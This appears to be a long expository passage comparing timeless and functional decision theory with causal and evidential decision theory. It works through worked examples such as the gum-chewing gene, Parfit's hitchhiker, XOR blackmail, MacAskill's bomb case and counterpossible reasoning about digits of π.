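The act node is different because it has parents. If s is the state of a parent, the act's factor is p(a | s), and conditioning divides it by the overall probability p(a). This ratio raises the probability of the states that make the act likely. Setting the act removes its factor, so the probabilities of those states do not change.

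An "evidential" version of TDT would condition on the output of the agent's computation. If no arrows point into that node, this version gives the same expected utilities as the version that sets the output. In these networks, TDT therefore differs from ordinary EDT only in which node the agent uses. Yudkowsky's informal statement of TDT evaluates expected utility "conditional upon" the computation's output.

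The two versions can give different results if the output has a parent. Suppose an agent's program breaks ties by checking whether a particular huge number is prime, and chooses "left" if it is. Someone has promised the agent $100 if the number is prime. A modeller might draw an arrow from the fact about the number to the agent's output. Conditioning on "left" would then make the $100 certain, while setting the output to "left" would leave its probability unchanged.

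The two calculations also differ if the agent is certain of its output. Conditioning on an option with probability zero would mean dividing by zero, so the evidential calculation gives no value for that option. Ordinary EDT has the same problem with acts, so an EDT agent that is certain it will take a $1 bill cannot evaluate taking a $100 bill instead, and it takes the $1. Setting a node doesn't require dividing by its probability, so it gives a value for every option.

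A further obstacle is that a computation has only one mathematically possible output. Conditioning on any other output means conditioning on a false mathematical statement, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has formally defined probabilities conditional on such statements. Some supporters of FDT hope that a theory of counterpossibles will provide a definition and make an evidential FDT possible.

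### The gum problem

The gum that protects the throat is a case in which EDT and TDT give different advice. Its ordinary causal network has three arrows:

gene → chewing
gene → abscess
chewing → abscess

The death rates in Yudkowsky's table are:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Does not have it | 8% | 11% |

Yudkowsky writes at one point that chewing and abscesses are independent given the gene. His table contradicts this, since chewing lowers the death rate whether or not the gene is present, so the arrow from chewing to abscess has to stay.

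Suppose again that half the population carries the gene. CDT sets the act, which leaves the agent's chance of carrying it at one half:

p(death | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.485
p(death | do(don't chew)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.55

EDT conditions on the act. With 90% of chewers and 10% of others carrying the gene, this gives:

p(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.809
p(death | don't chew) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.198

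The two pairs of figures use the same death rates and differ only in the weights. Carriers are 90% likely to chew gum, compared with 50% for the whole population, so learning that someone chews multiplies the chance that they carry the gene by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, from 0.5 to 0.9. Chewing gum is associated with a higher death rate in the population as a whole but a lower one within each group, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

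TDT uses the gated network, in which carriers of the gene run computation X and everyone else runs E:

output of E → chewing
output of X → chewing
gene → chewing
gene → abscess
chewing → abscess

For the statistics above to hold, a few people in each group must depart from their group's computation. The calculation below omits them, which does not change which option is better.

An agent that does not know which computation it runs has a 50% probability of carrying the gene, and setting an output leaves this alone. The risk of death for each pair of outputs is:

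| | X outputs "avoid gum" | X outputs "chew gum" |
|---|---|---|
| E outputs "avoid gum" | 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 55% | 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.89 = 50% |
| E outputs "chew gum" | 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 53.5% | 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.89 = 48.5% |

If the agent's decision is the output of X, changing it to "chew gum" lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in either row. If the decision is the output of E, changing it to "chew gum" lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points in either column. TDT therefore recommends chewing gum, whichever computation the agent runs and whatever the other one outputs. CDT's figure of 48.5% appears only where both computations output "chew gum", because CDT intervenes on the act, which makes the agent chew whether or not it has the gene.

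The agent and the other carriers of the gene all run X, so if X had output "avoid gum", they would all have avoided it, and avoiding gum would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene. An agent that thinks "if only I avoided gum, I probably wouldn't have the gene" is mistakenly imagining that its own output changes while the other carriers go on chewing.

Yudkowsky and Soares do a similar calculation for the more familiar version with smoking. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer with 99% probability, while people without it get cancer with 1% probability. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has, and so which of two decision functions it runs. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to having the lesion. Setting the output of the decision function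 run by people with the lesion to "smoke" then adds p × $1,000 to the agent's expected utility. The cancer terms are the same for both options, so they cancel out.

### Why TDT treats gum and boxes differently

Nozick had asked one-boxers what distinguishes Newcomb's problem from cases like the gum problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by relabelling a CDT agent's network for Newcomb's problem, in which a predisposition influences both the act and the prediction. They rename the predisposition "lesion", the prediction "cancer" and the state of box B "death". The result is a network for the smoking problem, and the calculation is unchanged. The same relabelling works for EDT's probabilities, so CDT and EDT must each treat the two problems alike.

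The analogy between Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem fails for FDT. In Newcomb's problem the prediction is a child of the agent's decision function, but in the smoking problem cancer is a child of the lesion and does not depend on the function's output. An agent following FDT can therefore take one box and also smoke. This answers Nozick for anyone who accepts the arrow from the function to the prediction. A causal theorist who rejects that arrow will still think the two problems have the same structure.

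The gum problem is weaker evidence against EDT than these figures suggest, because it is hard to see how the statistics could arise. In a population of causal theorists, everyone would start chewing as soon as the research came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. Yudkowsky therefore invents a world in which most people evolved to follow simple EDT and only carriers of the gene reason differently. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar difficulty about the smoking problem. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters the EDT agent from smoking would not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

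### The tickle defence

The tickle defence lets EDT recommend gum without changing the network. An agent that recognises the gene from its craving compares only the figures for carriers, 89% with gum and 99% without. An agent that notices no craving compares 8% with gum and 11% without. The figure is lower with gum in both cases.

In the gated network, noticing the craving amounts to observing the gate. An EDT agent needs this information to give the right advice, but a TDT agent does not. If introspection fails, as when people misjudge their own motives, EDT must rely on the meta-tickle defence, Eells's more elaborate version of the tickle defence.

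The defence has a price in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent has looked inward and is sure that it has the predisposition of a one-boxer. It then assigns a 99% probability to box B being full, whatever it goes on to do:

EU(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
EU(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

The agent takes both boxes, as Eells said it should. Yudkowsky would have liked a version of EDT that uses the defence for gum but not for the boxes, but he knows of no principle by which an agent could decide when to use it.

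Self-knowledge does not remove every unwanted correlation from EDT's calculations. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that must choose between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. If an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had struck. It therefore values taking the $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900, and takes the $1. An agent that intervenes on its act or its output does not change the probability of a cosmic ray, so it takes the $100.

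Knowing its own inclination makes this EDT agent's problem worse, because the surer it is that it tends to take $1, the more alarming it is to find itself taking $100. A defender could answer that the agent should never have held this belief about itself. If it had expected to take the $100, EDT would have recommended doing so. But EDT's recommendation would then depend on what the agent initially believed about its own behaviour, even though that behaviour is what it is trying to decide.

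### The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies

Yudkowsky and Soares give the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem:

| | Other twin cooperates | Other twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

David Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem with the other twin's act in place of the prediction. CDT's argument for defecting is therefore the same as its argument for taking both boxes. Neither twin's act influences the other's, so if p is the probability that the other twin cooperates, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. A causal theorist can add that a twin who cooperates and gets $1,000,000 gets it because the other twin cooperated, and that her own cooperation cost her $1,000.

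Both twins follow this reasoning and receive $1,000 each. TDT places the output of their shared computation in the network:

output of the computation → first twin's act → both payoffs
output of the computation → second twin's act → both payoffs

Setting the output to "cooperate" makes both twins cooperate, which is worth $1,000,000 to each. Setting it to "defect" is worth $1,000. An agent that follows EDT also cooperates, since it can infer its twin's cooperation from its own.

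Adding the computation node would not by itself change what CDT recommends. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out, a CDT agent whose network included the shared function would still intervene on its own act. That intervention cuts the arrow from the function to the act and leaves the other twin's probability of cooperating unchanged. A CDT agent could therefore use the network to predict other pairs of twins correctly and still defect against its own twin.

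The same paper notes that an FDT agent defects against a CDT agent, because the two do not share a decision function. With these payoffs, defecting against an opponent who is sure to defect earns $1,000, while cooperating earns nothing.

If the agent is unsure about its opponent, it can use a gating variable. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's computation with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with some fixed probability c. Then:

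EU(cooperate) = s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000
EU(defect) = $1,000 + (1 − s) × c × $1,000,000

The last term is the same in both lines, so cooperating is better when s exceeds one in a thousand, whatever c is. In this game, the agent should cooperate even with an opponent who is very probably not its twin, because defecting gains so little. The threshold is much higher when the payoffs are less lopsided. For example, if mutual cooperation pays $2, mutual defection pays $1, and a lone defector gets $3 while the cooperator gets nothing, s must exceed one half.

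The twins also provide a case in which conditioning and setting disagree about a decision rule. The physical graph of MacDermott and colleagues has these arrows:

source code → first twin's rule → first twin's act
source code → second twin's rule → second twin's act

In a physical causal graph, an agent that sets its own rule to "cooperate" cuts the arrow from the source code to the rule, so it learns nothing about its twin and defects. If it conditions on the rule instead, it learns about the source code and therefore about its twin, so it cooperates. In the logical-causal graph, the agent's rule has no parent, so the agent cooperates whether it sets the rule or conditions on it.

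### The formal rule

Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript describes TDT's procedure in words, without a formula. A computation works out how good the world would be given each of its possible outputs, then returns the output with the best result. Yudkowsky postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, the requirement that an option should still look best to an agent that is sure of choosing it.

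Yudkowsky and Soares supplied a formula for FDT in 2017. Theirs is easiest to read beside the rules for EDT and CDT:

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is its graph, and x is what it has observed. E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome under the stated condition, and argmaxₐ picks the option a that makes this value largest. In the third line, FDT(P, G, x) on the left is the action the procedure returns, while on the right it is the label of a node in the agent's model.

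The agent's model therefore contains a node whose label refers to the model itself. This is harmless, because the agent can have a node for its procedure's output without knowing what that output is. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain and use an accurate description of itself.

FDT's formula uses do because Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define the more direct operation they would like. That operation would take any mathematical statement and adjust all the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which the statement is true. It might give, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. Without such an operation, FDT requires a graph that already shows what depends on the function's output.

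Asking "What if I used a different decision function?" does not remove the need to reason about impossible outputs in Newcomb's problem. An agent can coherently imagine running another program, but the Predictor studied the program that the agent actually runs. Imagining a replacement therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, unless the agent also imagines that the Predictor foresaw the replacement's behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the agent would then be asking how the Predictor would have acted if the actual program had behaved differently, which is the same counterpossible as before.

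The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. EDT and CDT condition on it, while FDT uses it to select which node to set, because the function's output for each observation is a separate node. MacDermott and colleagues' version sets the whole decision rule, so its formula has no x. It is E(U | do(decision rule)), where U is the agent's utility. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, and both versions of FDT take one box.

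## What to do when an effect of the decision has already been observed

An agent that chooses a physical act has normally seen none of the act's effects, because they lie in the future. But a computation's output can influence a prediction that someone made years ago, and the agent may already have seen the prediction's results. When the agent considers a different output, it must either hold those results fixed or recalculate them along with everything else the output affects.

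### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take the agent to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her once they arrive. She cannot enforce payment, but she is very good at predicting. The agent is now at a cash machine in the city and has to decide whether to pay.

The output of the agent's computation, "pay" or "refuse", influences both the payment and the earlier rescue:

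output of the computation → payment → payoff
output of the computation → prediction → rescue → payoff

Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000, the payment costs 1 and the driver never makes a mistake. If the agent sets the output to "pay", it gets 1,000 − 1 = 999. If it sets the output to "refuse" and recalculates everything downstream, the driver leaves it in the desert and it gets 0. If it sets the output to "refuse" but holds the observed rescue fixed, it gets 1,000.

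| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Set the observed rescue aside | 999 | 0 |
| Keep the observed rescue | 999 | 1,000 |

The comparison of 999 with 0 comes from *Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026.

CDT and EDT both treat the rescue as fixed and recommend against paying the driver. Under CDT, paying cannot affect a journey that is already over. Under EDT, learning that it will pay is bad news for an agent that already knows it is in the city, because it means losing money. A driver who foresees this will leave followers of either theory behind.

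*Functional Decision Theory* has a version with a fallible driver. Death costs the equivalent of $1,000,000, the payment is $1,000, and the driver is right 99% of the time. Setting the rescue aside gives:

EU(pay) = 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
EU(refuse) = 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

An agent that kept the rescue would compare −$1,000 with $0 and refuse.

Yudkowsky gave TDT's answer in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). A TDT agent keeps what it knows about the starting state of its computation, but recalculates the descendants of the output even if it already knows their values. In the city, the agent reasons that the driver would have left it in the desert if it had decided not to pay. It can reason this way even if it promised nothing and didn't know at the time that the driver was making a prediction.

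The scenario that makes refusing look bad is one in which the agent never reaches the cash machine and so never refuses anyone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this complaint about a similar blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that "if the agent did A, it would do A" is trivially true in ordinary English, yet FDT can evaluate A by looking only at scenarios in which the agent does not do A. He advises the theory's defenders to talk only about supposing that FDT has a certain output, and not about what would happen if the agent acted in some way. The network already separates the two, because the output can be "refuse" even if the agent never gets an opportunity to refuse.

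### Two transparent boxes

Gary Drescher introduced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem in 2006. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A behind. An agent that sees both boxes full takes both if it follows CDT or EDT, and takes only box B if it follows FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that this is the hitchhiker problem in another setting. In each, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they predict that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. Many people would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is due to framing, since the hitchhiker story draws attention to a death in the desert and the other story to spare cash. It also seems immoral to cheat a rescuer but not a Predictor.

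They also argue that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold here, because it would take one box if it could not see what was in box B. An FDT agent would gain nothing from one.

Schwarz finds FDT's advice insane, because the million dollars is in plain view and taking both boxes is certain to bring $1,000 more. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The two sides also count winnings differently. Agents who take both boxes leave with more than others who see a full box, but across all the agents who enter the game, those who would take one box leave with more on average because they nearly always find box B full.

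### Four ways to set a computation node

For a physical act, two recipes for an intervention give the same result. One cuts the arrows into the node and then conditions on the chosen value. The other also forgets the observed values of the node's descendants before conditioning, but with a physical act there is nothing to forget. Hebbar observes that the recipes give different results for a computation node, because the agent can see that it is in town. He adds a second choice, whether to cut the incoming arrows at all, which makes four possible operations:

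| | Keep observed descendants | Forget observed descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Operation 1 | Operation 2 |
| Leave incoming arrows | Operation 3 | Operation 4 |

Operation 3 is ordinary conditioning, which Hebbar identifies with EDT. In the hitchhiker problem, an agent using operation 2 or 4 pays the driver, while an agent using operation 1 or 3 refuses unless it has a separate policy of honouring commitments it would have wanted to make earlier.

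Cutting the incoming arrows makes no difference in the hitchhiker case, but an example from Yudkowsky's 2009 post shows its purpose. An agent choosing among several actions has worked out that action 7 is worth 7. It then considers action 6, which is worth 6. It reasons that it always picks the best action, so if it picked action 6, that action would have to be worth at least 7. Cutting the arrows into the output blocks this inference from the output back to the calculation that produces it. An agent that leaves the arrows in place needs some other way to avoid the inference.

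### The termite letter

XOR blackmail shows that forgetting can also stop an agent from paying. (XOR is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) Levinstein and Soares take the case from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

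- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this, and the agent receives it.

Given the letter, paying means that there are no termites, so an EDT agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. The tickle defence does not help, because the letter still links the agent's payment to the state of the house, however well the agent knows its own inclinations. A CDT agent refuses, because it evaluates paying by intervening on the act, which leaves the chance of termites unchanged and only adds a loss of $1,000.

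FDT also refuses, but its network includes an arrow that CDT's lacks:

output on receiving the letter → prediction → letter
termites → letter

The letter is a shared effect of the output and the termites, so knowing about it makes them dependent, as with the wet pavement. An agent that remembers the letter when it sets its output will conclude that it has no termites if the output is "pay", and that it has them if the output is "refuse". An agent using operation 1 therefore pays, just as an EDT agent does. Under operations 2 and 4, the agent forgets the letter, so it learns nothing about termites from its own output and refuses.

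Suppose that 10% of houses have termites and the predictor is always right. An agent that would pay gets the letter only when its house is sound, and an agent that would refuse gets it only when its house is infested:

EU(pay) = 0.1 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.9 × (−$1,000) = −$100,900
EU(refuse) = 0.1 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.9 × $0 = −$100,000

Of 1,000 owners who would pay, 900 receive the letter and pay a total of $900,000. Of 1,000 who would refuse, 100 receive it and pay nothing. Each group has 100 infested houses, so paying only changes the circumstances in which the letter comes, according to Levinstein and Soares.

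They argue that refusing dominates paying, because an owner who pays loses $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if there are termites, and $1,000 instead of nothing if there are none. But the $1,001,000 loss never happens with an accurate predictor, because an owner who has termites and would pay doesn't get a letter. Refusing is still better, but only because it saves owners without termites $1,000 each.

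### A proof in place of the letter

Hebbar's logical version replaces the letter with a proof. Early in life, an agent proves that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. It also finds that burning the money doesn't influence whether it dies. Hebbar reports that an agent using operation 4 burns the $10 and an agent using operation 2 does not.

These verdicts make sense if the link between burning and dying runs through mathematical facts upstream of both. Cutting the incoming arrows breaks such a link, while forgetting descendants leaves it intact. On this reading, operation 1 keeps the money and operation 3 burns it. The four operations then give this advice:

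| Operation | Hitchhiker | Termite letter | Proof about the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cut arrows, keep descendants | Refuse | Pay | Keep the money |
| 2. Cut arrows, forget descendants | Pay | Refuse | Keep the money |
| 3. Leave arrows, keep descendants | Refuse | Pay | Burn it |
| 4. Leave arrows, forget descendants | Pay | Refuse | Burn it |

But a modeller could instead make the statement "exactly one of these will happen" a descendant of the agent's output, as the letter was, because it follows from the facts about burning and dying. Operation 4 would then discard the statement, and the agent would keep the money. Operation 1 would retain it, and the agent would burn the money. Only operations 2 and 3 lead to the same action in both networks.

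Hebbar uses operation 2 in his best attempt at a full statement of FDT, but says it is unclear whether operation 2 is better than operation 4. He also doubts that the case could arise. It is hard to see how an agent could prove such a statement by reasoning alone if burning the money did not influence its death.

### A node for the whole policy

An agent that chooses a policy does not have to forget anything. An output node represents what the agent's computation returns on one particular observation, whereas a policy node, such as MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule, contains an instruction for every observation the agent might make. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they also prefer policies, though the choice does not affect the problems in their paper.

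The agent evaluates each policy using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, picks the best one, and follows that policy's instruction for what it has actually observed. In the hitchhiker problem, the agent has a decision to make only if it reaches the city, so there are two policies, "pay if rescued" and "refuse if rescued". With the perfect driver, they are worth 999 and 0 respectively, so the agent pays once it is in the city. It uses the observation that it was rescued only to find the right instruction, not to re-evaluate the policies.

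The transparent boxes allow two observations and two acts, which makes four policies. With a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, their expected values are:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The best policy takes both boxes when box B is empty. The Predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, so this part of the policy does not influence the prediction, and the agent collects $1,000 whenever the Predictor has mistakenly left box B empty. Using separate output nodes leads to the same choice, because only the output for "full" has an arrow to the prediction.

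The two kinds of node can give different results when the outputs for different observations need to be coordinated. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in a red room and a blue room, and each wins $10 if one presses button A and the other presses button B. A copy that sets only the output for "red" doesn't know what the output for "blue" will be, so both buttons look equally good. If both copies break the tie by choosing A, they win nothing. One value of a policy node is "A in red, B in blue", which wins each copy $10. Both copies run the same computation, so they will choose the same policy.

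MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier probabilities means ignoring evidence. Suppose he initially thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found he prefers hummus. The avocado sandwich is better by his earlier probabilities, but he should obviously choose the hummus.

Demski replies that the earlier probabilities apply to policies. Suppose MacAskill started with a 70% probability of preferring avocado. Eating the sandwich he prefers is worth 1, and eating the other is worth 0. "Always choose avocado" is worth 0.7, while "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" is worth 1. Under the second policy, he chooses the hummus he turned out to prefer. Choosing a policy and updating on the evidence lead to different choices only when something else, such as a predictor, responds to what the agent would do in a situation it might not be in.

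### A bomb in plain sight

In MacAskill's strongest case against FDT, this difference is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and the Right box is empty but costs $100 to take.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict whether it would take Left or Right. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and that the bomb is in Left. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

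CDT and EDT take Right. FDT takes Left, because if the agent's computation had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same and there would be no bomb. MacAskill says that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain by saying that a similar principle would apply to near-certainty.

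A commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. In that case, an agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even a theory that chooses policies recommends taking Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rules out this response with a later version of the case, in which the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

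In this version, let V be the value of the agent's life in dollars. A policy of taking Left even when the agent sees a bomb has an expected cost of V × 10⁻²⁴, while a policy of taking Right when it sees a bomb costs almost exactly $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless V is more than 10²⁶ dollars.

Demski defends this answer. MacAskill describes the problem from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb, but the stated failure rate implies that other outcomes were possible. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite process that puts agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across the whole process. Among a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one would die and none would pay anything, whereas agents who would take Right would pay $100 almost every time.

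Heighn answered MacAskill in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) and returned to the case in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025). He defends the theory on the grounds that the prediction subjunctively depends on the agent's decision procedure.

Critics answer that the agent can see a bomb and will burn if it takes Left, and that it is not choosing for a trillion trillion others. MacAskill does not find it compelling to judge a choice by how the agent would do in worlds it is not in. Schwarz makes much the same point about an agent that could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Blackmailers may leave alone people who would refuse to pay, but this agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

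This dispute depends heavily on the stipulated failure rate. If V is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if the predictor fails less than about once in 100,000 times. Anyone who found such a note in real life would surely have more doubt than that about the predictor's record, and FDT would then recommend Right. The theories disagree only about an agent without such doubt, but that case is enough for MacAskill's argument.

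MacAskill thinks CDT can recommend becoming someone who pays the driver, but that paying is the wrong act once the agent is in the city. Some causal theorists take a similar view of Newcomb's problem, recommending a disposition to take one box but not the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory of rational choice should not advise agents to stop following it, as CDT does when they expect to meet predictors. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way.

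Guaranteed Payoffs also conflicts with the view that the hitchhiker should pay. In the city, the agent knows that it is safe and that paying will only lose it money, so the principle requires it to refuse. An agent using Operation 2 pays the driver because it sets aside the observed rescue, and takes Left because it sets aside the observed bomb. Someone who wants to pay the driver and take Right needs a different reason for paying. For blackmail and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about. By the same reasoning, a hitchhiker who minds cheating a rescuer more than losing the fare would pay under CDT, and the driver could predict this.

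## Justifying arrows between mathematical facts

An agent can set aside the observed effects of its output only if its network already shows which facts are effects. For a physical fact such as the hitchhiker's rescue, the modeller can tell whether it is an effect by examining how the driver makes her prediction. The payoff may also depend on other computations, such as a simplified model of the agent that the Predictor runs, or a digit of π that helps determine what goes into a box. The modeller must still use their own judgement to decide which of these results would be different if the agent's output were different.

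### What follows from a false equation

All but one of the outputs that an agent considers are mathematically impossible, so supposing any of the others is a counterpossible. In ordinary logic, a single false equation can be used to prove anything. Suppose that 678 × 987 = 669168. The product is actually 669186, so 669186 = 669168, and subtracting 669168 from both sides gives 18 = 0. Dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0, which implies that a box containing a million dollars is empty.

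Mathematicians reason like this on purpose when they refute a claim. To refute the claim that there is a largest prime, for example, they suppose it is true and accept whatever follows until they reach a contradiction. Schwarz points out that FDT cannot work if its agents must suppose outputs in the same way. They would have to accept that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

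An agent that is still deliberating can at first suppose either output without meeting a contradiction, like the observer who has not noticed that 678 × 987 must end in 6. But the agent's procedure and inputs entail its output, and it may know both the procedure and the inputs. If it finds a short proof that it will take one box, it can also prove "if my output is 'both boxes', I will receive a billion dollars", because ordinary logic counts any conditional with a false "if" clause as true. For the same reason, it can prove "if my output is 'both boxes', I will receive nothing". An agent that is better at predicting itself will run into this problem sooner.

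The agent's probabilities can also be incoherent even if it does not know that the output it supposes is false. Schwarz notes that the agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since it could not calculate anything without them. Those axioms entail that the supposition is false. The agent is therefore certain of some statements but not of what follows from them, which violates the standard laws of probability. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can easily adapt a theorem by James Joyce to FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preference, but it assumes that probabilities remain coherent under supposition.

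People seem to distinguish useful counterpossibles from useless ones, as mathematicians did when they reasoned about Fermat's last theorem before its proof. Yudkowsky notes that they would have treated "2 = 1 implies Fermat's last theorem" differently from the implications they relied on, although it is just as valid.

Logicians have tried to account for this difference. In Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's theories, a conditional is true if its "then" clause holds in the nearest possible worlds where its "if" clause does. An impossible "if" clause holds in no possible world, so every counterpossible is trivially true. Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997) is among the works that add impossible worlds, so that some counterpossibles can be false. Work on the subject continues in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), which cites all three philosophers. Adding impossible worlds prevents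 the explosion, but an agent also needs to know which of them are nearest, because they include worlds where only its own output changes and worlds where the Predictor's changes too.

The forum post *my intuitions on counterlogical reasoning* suggests that supposing a different truth value for A may also change the truth of "A implies C", if that implication was derived from A and C. This removes the contradiction, but the agent still has to decide which implications to give up. Schwarz raises a similar question about FDT. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one act in one problem and a different act in another. If changing the first recommendation could also change the second, FDT might favour an act because of what a different act would achieve in the other problem.

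### A digit of π and a full box

TDT tells an agent to treat its choice as settling the output of its own computation and of every other computation that depends on it. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Gary Drescher reports asking Yudkowsky what "depends" means. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if, given our current, incomplete knowledge of mathematics, supposing various outputs for C lets us infer something new about D's output. Drescher then found a case in which this definition leads to a wrong choice.

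This problem is a variant of the transparent boxes. The Predictor runs a perfect simulation of what the agent would do on seeing a million dollars in box B. It also computes whether a very distant digit of π is zero. The agent knows which digit this is but can only give it a 10% chance of being zero. The Predictor fills box B if either the simulation takes one box or the digit is zero, but not both.

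The agent sees a million dollars in box B. If it supposes that its output is "one box", it infers that the simulation also took one box, so the digit is not zero. If it supposes that its output is "both boxes", it infers that the simulation took both, so the box can be full only because the digit is zero. The digit therefore depends on the agent's output by Yudkowsky's definition.

Now suppose the agent would pay a billion dollars for the digit to be zero. Using TDT, the agent would compare $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,001,000 plus a billion for taking both, and would take both. Drescher objects that the agent has no choice about a digit of π.

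He checks this by imagining many players, each with a different digit. The digit is zero for about 10% of those who would take one box on seeing the million, and for about 10% of those who would take both. But the first group finds box B full in 90% of games and the second in only 10%. If everyone takes both boxes when box B is empty, the average winnings are:

Would take one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100
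Would take both: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Everyone who sees the million and takes both boxes has a zero digit, but only because people who would take both boxes never see the million unless their digit is zero.

### Looking at a box and proving a theorem

Yudkowsky saw two ways to repair TDT. One was to build a complete network of mathematics that records which facts make which others true. Readers of Drescher's post doubted that such a network could exist, since mathematical facts imply one another in circles and there are infinitely many of them.

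Yudkowsky preferred to separate what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what it learns by looking. The agent knows that exactly one of the two statements is true because it has seen a full box, so the box should have a physical node:

output of the computation → simulation → box B
digit of π → box B

Setting the output now changes what is in the box but not the digit, just as it changed whether the termite letter arrived but not whether there were termites. Yudkowsky's general rule is that once a computation has finished somewhere in the physical world, the modeller should give its result a physical node. Anything the agent learns from that result then descends from the node. Without such a rule, he says, an agent could seem to control the price of fish, because someone could always report whether its choice and the price "matched".

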